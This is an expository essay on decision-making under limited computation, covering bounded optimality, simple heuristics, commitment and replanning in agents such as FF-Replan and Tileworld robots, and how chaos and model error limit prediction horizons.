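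Standard expected utility theory does not address how to choose with limited time and computation, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for such costs, and suspected that trying to would lead to a paradox.

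Valuing computations one at a time can make an agent stop too early, since two calculations may each be too small to change the decision and yet change it together. Russell and Devika Subramanian moved from single computations to whole programs in 1995. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the same environments:

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E).$$

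Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $\ell$ on $M$ in environments $E$. A program that thinks for too long misses its deadlines, which lowers $V$, so the formula has no separate term for time spent thinking. A bounded-optimal program can make some decisions badly if fixing them would lose more utility elsewhere than it gained. Because the best program is usually too hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, giving it a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on the original machine.

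The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea, *resource rationality*, to explain how people think. They assume that the mind makes the best use of its limited resources, and derive predictions from that. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, express the idea as a choice among the heuristics $H_B$ that a brain $B$ can carry out:

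$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(t_h,\rho)]\Big).$$

A person who uses a heuristic gives up whatever else they could have done with the mental resources $\rho$ during the time $t_h$ that the heuristic takes. In one of the heuristics that Prystawski and colleagues model, the person looks only one step ahead and takes the step that brings them closest to the goal.

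Chess can illustrate how the three ideas differ. A player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move is estimating the value of a computation. Bounded optimality is a standard for a programmer who must choose one program to run on a given computer against given opponents. A psychologist who assumes resource rationality might explain why people look only a few moves ahead by arguing that looking further isn't worth the extra time and effort.

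That last kind of explanation is hard to refute. It belongs to *rational analysis*, a broader approach that explains a behaviour as the best solution to a problem the organism faces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people don't behave as such an analysis predicts, a common response is to revise the assumed goal or constraints. A constraint that the modeller adds after seeing the data explains little unless someone can measure it separately.

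### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. If the traveller needs fifteen minutes to decide whether a ten-minute sum is worthwhile, it would be better just to do the sum. The traveller might also ask whether the decision is worth fifteen minutes, then whether that question is worth the time, and so on without end. This is the *regress objection* to the idea that agents should optimise their own thinking.

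Many economists came to treat bounded rationality as ordinary maximising with search costs added. Simon granted that an observer who could weigh the cost of finding further options against their payoffs could calculate exactly how persistent an agent should be. But agents generally don't know these costs, and a theory of what they should do has to start from that fact.

The usual answer to the regress is that something other than the agent can do the optimising before the decision comes up. A programmer can test several ways of dividing up the time in a chess game, over thousands of games, and install the one that wins most often. If the winner is "spend a thirtieth of the remaining time on each move", the program does one division per move without evaluating the rule. Learning can do the same job within an agent's lifetime, and evolution can do it over many generations. Simon allowed in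 a footnote that one might judge an organism by the survival value of how it chooses. Rational analysis, as Chater and Oaksford describe it in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, is likewise about why the mind suits its goals and surroundings, and a person's mind can suit them without that person having done the analysis.

This stops the regress for the agent, but something else, such as a programmer or natural selection, still has to do the optimising, and may do it imperfectly. The programmer has to stop testing at some point, probably when a rule seems good enough. Natural selection favours whatever beats the available rivals, which may be far from the best possible. A rule that worked in the old environment may also work badly in a new one. For example, a programmer who tunes a chess program's rule on two-hour games learns little about how well it will work in five-minute games.

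### When simple rules predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that heuristics often save effort without sacrificing accuracy, because a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one even when computation is unlimited.

Two of these rules are for judging from several clues which of two things is larger, better or more likely. *Tallying* gives every clue equal weight and chooses the option with more clues in its favour. *Take-the-best* goes through the clues from the most reliable to the least and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two options. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules on 20 data sets with multiple regression, a statistical method that weights the clues to best fit the data. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, take-the-best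 was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent.

The explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways that a modeller can do something about. *Bias* is how far a method's predictions miss on average, over all the samples of data that it might have received. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. If we measure errors by their squares,

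$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is variation that no method could predict. A flexible method has little bias, but it also fits the accidents of its particular sample, so its variance is high. A rigid rule has more bias and less variance.

For example, a driver has timed four trips on each of two roads and wants to estimate how much faster one is than the other. The times on each road have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate, so its expected squared error equals its variance, $20^2/4+20^2/4=200$. The driver could instead ignore the records and assume that the roads are equally fast. That estimate has no variance, and if one road is 10 minutes faster, its squared error is 100, half as large. With 100 trips on each road, the variance of the first estimate falls to 8, making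 it much more accurate than the second.

Which estimate is better depends on what the driver wants it for. If the driver only wants to pick the faster road, and the times follow a bell curve, the road with the lower average time from four trips is the faster one about 76 per cent of the time. Assuming that the roads are equal does not help with that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance add up this simply only for squared errors. They combine differently when every mistake counts the same, however large.

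The main objection to Gigerenzer's claim is that someone has to pick the right simple rule. In a 2016 comparison cited by the encyclopedia, Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek found that for almost every data set, some simple model predicted well, but no single simple model did well on all of them. Gigerenzer's side largely accepts this and builds it into the theory. A heuristic has *ecological rationality* to the extent that it suits the environment in which an agent uses it. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that heuristics are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. For example, "Cross when the light is green" works well in a city where drivers stop at red lights. Van der Merwe and Broadbent (2024), in *A beginner’s guide to crossing the road*, argue that people generally cope with unpredictable systems by using rules like this,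 which work as long as other things are equal.

Claiming that a rule suits its environment requires describing that environment, which Bullock and Todd point out in *Made to Measure* isn't straightforward. For instance, some problems come up much more often than others, so simply counting the problems a rule gets right could be misleading.

Simple heuristics may sometimes predict better than regression for reasons other than their simplicity. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of a statistical method that starts from prior assumptions and lets data modify them. The two heuristics correspond to assumptions so strong that data barely change them, and ordinary regression corresponds to having almost none. In their simulations, the method predicted best with assumptions of intermediate strength. The heuristics therefore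 seem to beat regression because a moderate amount of bias helps when data are scarce, and giving weaker clues less weight seems better than ignoring them. These results concern accuracy, so an agent short of time may still do well to use a heuristic.

Such an agent still has to know which heuristic to use. Take-the-best tends to do well when one clue is much more informative than the rest, and tallying when the clues are about equally informative. An agent with plenty of data can find out how informative each clue is, but then it has less need for a simple rule. If it has little data, it has to rely on what worked in similar situations before, and in an unfamiliar environment it may not have encountered any.

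## When to keep to a plan and when to replan

An agent with a plan has to decide how long to stick to it, because the world changes while the agent is thinking and acting. An agent that reconsiders after every change may get very little done, but one that never reconsiders may walk for an hour to a shop that closed while it was on the way.

### Why agents commit

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention partly around this problem. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of larger plans that are usually incomplete and looser than the fixed sequences of actions that planning software produces. Someone can plan to buy a book today without having decided which way to walk to the shop or how to pay.

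Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. They started from the problem that deliberation takes time, and the facts it relies on may change before it ends. Committing to a plan reduces the deliberation needed. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. It can ignore options that would make it miss the meeting and plan the rest of its day on the assumption that it will attend.

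In one agent design, a *compatibility filter* discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be crude and will sometimes let through or block the wrong options. A second mechanism, the *filter override*, detects problems and opportunities important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. An agent is *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plans and *bold* when it keeps to them.

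Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer screen by replacing its picture tube. On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. Rosie is right to reconsider, because turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired, spends a long time comparing repair with replacement, and chooses repair, which is slightly better. Rosie would have done better to replace the tube immediately and move on to the next job.

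No filter can get every such case right. To know that deliberation will be worthwhile, Rosie would have to know what it will conclude, in which case there would be no need to deliberate. A designer can only set the override by the average value of computation for each kind of surprise. If reconsidering takes two minutes and saves thirty minutes whenever it changes the plan, it is worth doing for the kinds of surprise where it changes the plan more than one time in fifteen.

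### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How bold an agent should be therefore depends on its surroundings. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulation for studying this. A robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points by filling holes with tiles. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear as it works, at rates the experimenter sets.

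Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans more or less often. The boldest carried out its whole plan before making another, and the most cautious reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, the cautious agent did better, because it gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Slower planning favoured the bold agent.

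A later experiment gave stronger support for commitment. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* used a richer Tileworld in which the robot also had to refuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. At every rate of change, the most committed agent, which seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, had a higher average score than the least committed one, which stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

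Its advantage was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate of change. The $t$ statistic (the difference in average scores divided by its standard error) was 1.12 at the slowest rate (level 1), 7.00 at level 20 and 0.71 at the fastest (level 60). In the slowest world, there was usually enough time to deliberate, and scores varied a lot. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack explains the peak in between by two opposing effects. When the world changes faster, an agent loses more by spending time thinking, but it also loses more by missing opportunities.

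The two experiments gave conflicting results for fast-changing worlds. One likely reason is that agents in the richer Tileworld had more to deliberate about, so each interruption took more time. Both experiments also scored agents on many small tasks, where a robot that makes a bad decision loses some points and goes on to the next hole. Their average scores are therefore a poor guide to a world in which one bad decision can end the whole attempt.

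### Planning again after every step

If planning is fast enough, an agent can replan all the time. *Model predictive control*, which engineers have used in oil refineries and chemical plants since the 1970s, works as follows:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Compute the best sequence of actions for the next $H$ steps.
3. Carry out the first action only.
4. Discard the rest of the sequence and return to the first step.

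The second step solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}c(s_k,a_k)+V_{\text{end}}(s_H),\qquad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each step, $f$ is the model's prediction of the next state, and $V_{\text{end}}$ is an estimate of the cost that remains after the planning horizon.

Suppose a boat crosses a river in ten moves, and the current carries it one metre downstream during each move. The boat's model leaves out the current. If the boat follows a fixed plan to head straight across, it lands ten metres downstream of its target. If it measures its position after each move and plans the next one to return to the correct line, each correction cancels the previous metre of drift while the current adds another. The boat then lands one metre off, even though its model still leaves out the current.

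Constant replanning needs computing power, which may be scarce. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that uses a planetary rover as its example, lists processing power among replanning's weak points, along with safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. An agent can save computation by replanning only when something goes wrong, or only when trouble is likely enough. *Towards probabilistic plan management* (Hiatt and Simmons, 2007) describes a system that estimates the probability that a conflict in its schedule will actually occur before deciding whether to replan. In simulations, this greatly reduced the total time spent replanning.

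A short planning horizon can also lead the agent into a state where it can no longer avoid failure. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If its controller plans only two seconds ahead, it doesn't account for a wall until the wall is 60 metres away, when replanning can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers therefore often require each plan to end in a state where a known safe action is available. Here, the car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road it knows to be clear.

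### FF-Replan

An agent that replans can use a much simpler model, because it can correct errors as they appear. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes an extreme case, a program that ignores probability altogether. Before it starts, the program replaces each action that has several possible outcomes with actions that have one outcome each. It then passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and follows the resulting plan. If it reaches an unexpected state, it makes a new plan from there.

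One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as though the agent could choose which one occurs. If a robot drops a block one time in four, the first version leaves out the drop, while the second includes dropping the block as an action the robot can choose.

The version of FF-Replan that plans for the most likely outcome won the first international competition for probabilistic planning, in 2004. Most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Planners had 15 minutes to attempt each problem up to 30 times, and FF-Replan succeeded every time in 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. Yoon and colleagues later ran the version that considers every outcome, and it succeeded every time in all 14. A failed action does little harm in these problems, since the robot can pick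 up a dropped block and a lost lorry can drive back.

The remaining problems gave more mixed results, some of which appear below.

| Problem | Likeliest outcome: successes in 30 | Every outcome: successes in 30 | Best other planner: successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres, spares only on one route | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| The same, but the driver can pay for roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
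| Air travel in which each stage rarely succeeds | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two tyre problems are informative because they are so similar. In the first, a driver who gets a flat tyre without a spare is stuck for good. FF-Replan did not look for the route with spare tyres, and it succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts. In the second, roadside help was available, so the driver could always continue after a flat, and FF-Replan succeeded every time.

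Air travel was difficult for a different reason. Each attempt at a stage of the journey will most likely change nothing, so the traveller has to keep trying. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each attempt therefore finds no way to reach the destination.

FF-Replan was not an official entrant in the 2006 competition, but it would also have outperformed the winner in eight of nine domains. Yoon and colleagues say this is partly because many of the competition problems did not require careful reasoning about probabilities.

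### Why FF-Replan takes the mountain road

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, called a problem *probabilistically interesting* if a planner loses something important by ignoring probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (treszkai, 2018) says that such a problem has several routes to the goal, a choice that affects which one the agent takes, and a dead end that is avoidable in a non-trivial way. The last condition means that, at some point on the way to the goal, the agent can choose between two actions that both leave a chance of success, but one is more likely to lead to a dead end.

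In Little and Thiebaux's example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work. Climbing down alone is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as if it will succeed. A planner that represents every possible outcome as a separate action chooses the successful climb. Both recommend climbing because it takes fewer steps.

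The same thing happens to the traveller choosing between the mountain road and the junction town. The mountain road is open with probability 0.6, so the likeliest-outcome planner treats it as certainly open. In the town, the likeliest outcome is that all three roads are open, so the planner treats that route as certain too. It then chooses the mountain road because that route has fewer steps. Four times in ten the road is blocked, and replanning fails because the traveller has no other route from there.

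Giving each outcome a weight of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability, makes the path with the lowest total weight the most probable one. This solves the roof problem, since calling for help succeeds with probability 1, but it doesn't help the traveller. Arriving in the town has eight possible outcomes, one for each combination of open and closed roads. The most probable, with all three open, has probability $0.6^3=0.216$, so the planner chooses the mountain road, which has probability 0.6. Seven of the eight combinations would let the traveller through the town, with a total probability of 0.936, but the planner compares single paths and doesn't add their probabilities together.

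If the traveller could turn back from a blocked mountain road and go to the town instead, the same optimism would do little harm. Trying the mountain first would then succeed with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.936\approx0.974$, assuming the mountain road and the town's roads close independently.

### When replanning needs protection

Without dead ends, replanning is safe if the agent's model includes every outcome that can occur, because the agent will almost certainly reach the goal eventually. Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent can reach the goal from all of them. Then from any state, some plan of at most $n$ actions leads to the goal if each action has the outcome the plan assumes. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $p > 0$, an agent that always takes a shortest such plan has at least a $p^n$ chance of arriving within $n$ steps, wherever it starts.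 The chance that it hasn't arrived after $m$ periods of $n$ steps is at most $(1-p^n)^m$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows.

The agent can still be inefficient. In the 2006 Blocksworld problems, the every-outcome version of FF-Replan averaged 73 actions on its successful attempts, while a planner called FOALP averaged 37 and succeeded more often. The guarantee doesn't apply if the agent has a deadline or limited fuel, since running short of time or fuel can create a dead end.

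Replanning needs a safeguard against dead ends when the agent may take an action that risks one, a less risky action is available, and the agent's simplified model leaves out the difference in risk. If all the available actions are equally risky, considering the risk can't improve the choice. If an action leads only to a dead end, even a planner that ignores probabilities will avoid it, provided its model includes that outcome.

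One protection, known as *policy rollout*, is to simulate each possible first action many times, let FF-Replan choose the remaining actions, and compare how often each first action leads to success. In a thousand simulated journeys on each route, the traveller would arrive about 600 times by the mountain road and 936 times through the town. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems and found a significant improvement.

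They also proposed sampling many possible futures, making a plan for each as though the agent knew what would happen, and taking the first action that comes up most often. That would not help the traveller. The mountain road is open in 60% of futures, and the shortest plan in each of those uses it, so the method would choose the mountain road. A planner should compare how well each action does across all the futures, including those in which it isn't the best choice.

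A planner can also deal with dead ends before it starts acting. *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* presents PRP, a planner that computes a policy in advance. On problems with potential dead ends, PRP had a perfect success rate, while an improved replanner that samples possible futures did not. But Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited, and study how to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can still follow the rule of never taking an action it can't reverse.

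### Leaving choices until later

A planner can also reduce the need for replanning by deciding less in advance. *Least-commitment planning* puts off any choice that the planner doesn't yet have to make. If a traveller must renew a passport and buy a suitcase before flying, the plan puts both errands before the flight but leaves their order open. If the passport office is closed in the morning, the traveller can buy the suitcase first without changing the plan. A plan that leaves the order of ten independent errands open covers $10!$, or about 3.6 million, possible orders.

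Some planning programs of the 1970s left choices open while they were working out a plan. Bratman and colleagues recommended that agents also act on plans that are still incomplete, because predictions about the details of the distant future are often wrong and because incomplete plans conflict with each other less. For example, someone who spends all their cash at lunch can't carry out a plan to pay cash for a book later, but they can still carry out a plan simply to buy the book, since they could use a credit card.

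The main objection to leaving choices open is that it makes planning harder. A planner that fixes the order of its actions can compute exactly what state each one will lead to, and so estimate how far that state is from the goal. A planner that leaves the order open has to account for many possible states at once. Around 2000, planners that fixed the order, including FF, became much faster than those that did not. FF-Replan orders every action, then discards the plan and makes a new one at the first unexpected outcome. When planning takes a fraction of a second, recomputing a detailed plan can be easier than keeping a flexible one.

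Postponing a choice works when the options stay available. If an agent needs to book the only flight this week, it may lose the seat by waiting. Bratman and colleagues require an agent to fill in its plans in time to carry them out, so an agent that postpones choices still has to keep track of when each one must be made.

### Bottlenecks that many plans share

When nobody knows how to reach a goal, even an incomplete plan may be wrong from the start. Wentworth (2022), in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, considers someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The available theories don't work, and surprises are almost certain. Wentworth advises this person to imagine many plans, treat each as a prediction of how things might go, and work on *robust bottlenecks*, the problems they would have to solve under many of those plans.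 Examples include building prototypes quickly, measuring electric fields inside materials, and finding out how to reproduce strange results.

Suppose an inventor has five designs for an amplifier and considers each equally likely to be the one that works. If four of them require purer materials, work on purification has an 80% chance of being useful, compared with 20% for work that only one design needs. If an experiment then rules out one of those four, three of the four remaining designs still need purer materials.

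Wentworth accepts that following a single plan usually works well when the path is familiar, as it is for a high-school student who is sure about becoming a doctor. But Wentworth argues that even this student would lose little by choosing a degree that is also useful outside medicine, and that such a degree would help a lot if medicine didn't work out.

The strongest objection is that people can only look for bottlenecks in plans they have thought of. All five of the inventor's designs may share a false assumption, which would make their shared need for purification much weaker evidence than it seems. Wentworth hopes that a problem that arises under many known assumptions will also matter under assumptions nobody has considered, but this depends on how varied the imagined plans are. The amplifier example is weak evidence too, because Wentworth chose it knowing which problems had turned out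 to matter. One reader who liked the essay still found it rather vague and wanted more examples.

### Stubborn goals

Wentworth's inventor changes plans readily but keeps the same goal, and people seem to behave similarly. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes a study in which children and adults chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stick with their choice after learning this. They had not yet invested anything in it, so reluctance to waste past effort can't explain their behaviour.

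Holton and colleagues suggest that stable goals have three benefits. They save mental effort, since someone who decided in the morning to cook lasagne can ignore ingredients for other meals. They also protect a considered decision from temptation, such as a takeaway on the way home. And they provide motivation when the real reward is distant or abstract. People may play football for exercise and company, but trying to score gives them a definite aim from moment to moment during the match.

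An agent with stable goals needs some way to give them up. Holton and colleagues propose that people mostly monitor how well the current goal is going and reconsider when progress falls below some standard, instead of continually comparing it with every alternative. In one experiment, people working towards a goal responded more to a fall in its value than to an equivalent rise in the value of another goal. This works much like a filter override that is triggered by trouble with the present plan but not by most attractive alternatives. It saves attention, but people miss some better goals as a result.

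This defence of stubbornness explains why some persistence is useful, but it doesn't show that people persist by the right amount. In laboratory tasks, overcommitment usually lowers people's scores. Holton and colleagues reply that such tasks leave out many of the drawbacks of changing goals in ordinary life, such as letting down a friend who has already bought the pasta. That may be true, but, as with rational analysis in general, these drawbacks explain little unless someone measures them. A better test would be whether people become more committed when information is hard to gather or temptation is likely, as the theory predicts. Holton and colleagues list whether people can adjust their commitment in this way as an open question.

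## How chaos and model errors limit prediction

An agent can correct for surprises by replanning, but each new plan still relies on a forecast of what the agent's actions will lead to. Small errors in the agent's measurement of the present state, or in its model of how states change, limit how far ahead that forecast is useful. Both kinds of error can grow from step to step, and in a chaotic system they grow quickly.

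### Chaos and the prediction horizon

On a billiard table, as in any other chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, although the system itself stays within bounds. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written $\lambda$, is the average rate of this growth. If two trajectories start a very small distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

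until it becomes comparable to the size of the whole system. Suppose a forecast is useful as long as its error stays below a tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T)=\Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks, so better measurement extends it little. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely adds 3.3 days, however long the horizon already was. An agent whose initial error is a thousandth of the largest error it can tolerate can predict ten days ahead. To predict twenty days ahead, it would need an initial error of a millionth of that limit, and for thirty days, a billionth.

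How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the characteristic time $1/\lambda$ at less than a second for chaos among neurons. It is probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. The mantle may well be chaotic, but its chaos would develop too slowly to affect anyone's plans.

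### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how error grows on a simplified pinball table. Three round discs of radius $R=2$ cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of $L=5$ cm between them. There is no friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

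Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disc by a distance $b$. It hits the disc at an angle $\theta$, where $b=R\sin\theta$. A second ball on a parallel path, shifted sideways by a tiny distance $db_0$, hits at an angle that differs by $d\theta=db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db_0/R$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the two balls leave in directions $2\,d\theta$ apart. They travel at least $L$ before reaching the next disc, and by then the distance between their paths is

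$$db_1\ \ge\ 2L\,d\theta\ \ge\ \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0=5\,db_0.$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds the radius of a disc by the fourth bounce. With a thousand times more precision, it exceeds the radius by the eighth. Another thousandfold improvement reduces the initial error to $10^{-10}$ m, about the diameter of an atom, but the error still grows to 2.4 cm by the twelfth bounce.

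Heninger overstates how much quantum mechanics limits prediction, arguing that it rules out anything better than atomic precision and that even a superintelligence therefore could not predict more than 12 bounces. The uncertainty principle restricts position and velocity jointly, and for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second it would allow a precision of about $10^{-17}$ m. The constant jitter of the atoms in the ball and the discs is a more realistic obstacle. Correcting this makes little difference to the argument, because ten million times more precision adds only ten more predictable bounces.

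### When the model is wrong

Perfect measurement doesn't help an agent whose model is wrong. Suppose each prediction of the next state adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most $K$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{K^H-1}{K-1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of the same form and calls this the *compounding-error problem*. If a robot's model is wrong by 1 mm per step and $K$ is 1.2, the error after 50 steps could reach 45 metres. If $K$ is 1, it is at most 5 cm. If $K$ is 0.8, earlier errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds 5 mm.

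Planning can make model errors more harmful. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to find actions whose results its model overestimates. This is called *model exploitation*. The more an agent searches with a flawed model, the more chances it has to find such actions.

A model's one-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of a learned model on a task called TwoRoom. The largest one-step error was seven times the smallest. Versions with lower error planned better when the goal was near, but when the goal was further away, the two most accurate versions did worse than an agent that acted at random. A comparison on one model and one task can't show how common this is, but it does show that a model with low one-step error can still plan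 badly for distant goals.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce compounding error. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly, so it doesn't have to use its own predictions as inputs. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns where its model is unreliable and plans fewer steps ahead there. Long simulated runs can also work if the model is built for them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports less compounding when it uses 100 models instead of an earlier method's five and keeps the signals inside each network at a steady scale. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such methods help but none eliminates the problem.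 One of them is to return regularly to real observations, as model predictive control does at every step.

### How far ahead to plan with a poor model

If errors grow with every step, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead, even when looking further takes no extra computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. They scored every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards about 100 steps away still counted. The planner estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. It could plan with any of 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They repeated the test with 1,000 data sets for each problem and each amount of data.

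On average, the best discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, which amounts to looking only two or three steps ahead. It rose as the planner received more data.

The explanation resembles the trade-off between bias and variance that lets simple rules predict better than regression. With a discount factor of 0, the planner just takes the highest immediate reward in each state, so wrong transition probabilities can't mislead it. With a factor near 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be the best one, depending on the transition probabilities, and a planner with little data may choose a policy that looks best only by accident. For a planner that knows the rewards and has seen each action $n$ times in each state, Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

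$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}.$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor for scoring, $\gamma$ is the one for planning, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. There are $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ policies that could be best. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which disappears as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ but shrinks with more data.

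A similar pattern appeared when the planner had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In RockSample, a standard test in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, the planner always earned the most with a moderate search depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

The random problems probably exaggerate how short the horizon should be. Each action in them can lead to five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. In a maze whose only reward is 30 steps away, a planner that looks three steps ahead has no basis for choosing a direction, so a horizon that short won't help, however poor the model is.

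Researchers can train a forecasting model to predict only the next step or many steps ahead. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proved that models trained over long horizons tend to do well over short ones too, but models trained over short horizons often do poorly over long ones. Long horizons also make training harder, because in a chaotic system a tiny change to the model's parameters can greatly change its distant forecasts. This sensitivity grows exponentially with the horizon, at a rate set by the Lyapunov exponent.

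They then trained neural networks on four simulated systems. As the training horizon lengthened, the forecasts first improved and then got worse. The best training horizon differed from both a single step and the horizon used for testing. They found the same pattern in simulated climate data, sea temperatures and Amazon's share price. In a simulated food web, the best horizon was longer when training used more computing time, so a horizon chosen in a quick trial may be too short for the full training run.

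### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. The formula for the prediction horizon doesn't imply a fixed limit, because a smaller initial error always gives a little more time. The atmosphere behaves differently because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

Suppose an error takes four days to spread from large storms to the whole globe, two days from clusters of clouds to large storms, one day from single clouds to clusters, and half as long for each smaller scale. However small the initial error, it affects the whole globe within $4+2+1+\tfrac12+\dots=8$ days. Edward Lorenz described such a cascade in 1969, and many researchers now reserve the term *butterfly effect* for it.

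Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), measured the limit in ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Reducing the initial error to a tenth of its present size extended the forecast about as much as the logarithmic formula implies. Further reductions extended it less and less, until the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Today's forecasts start with errors well above the size at which this happens, so better observations would still help.

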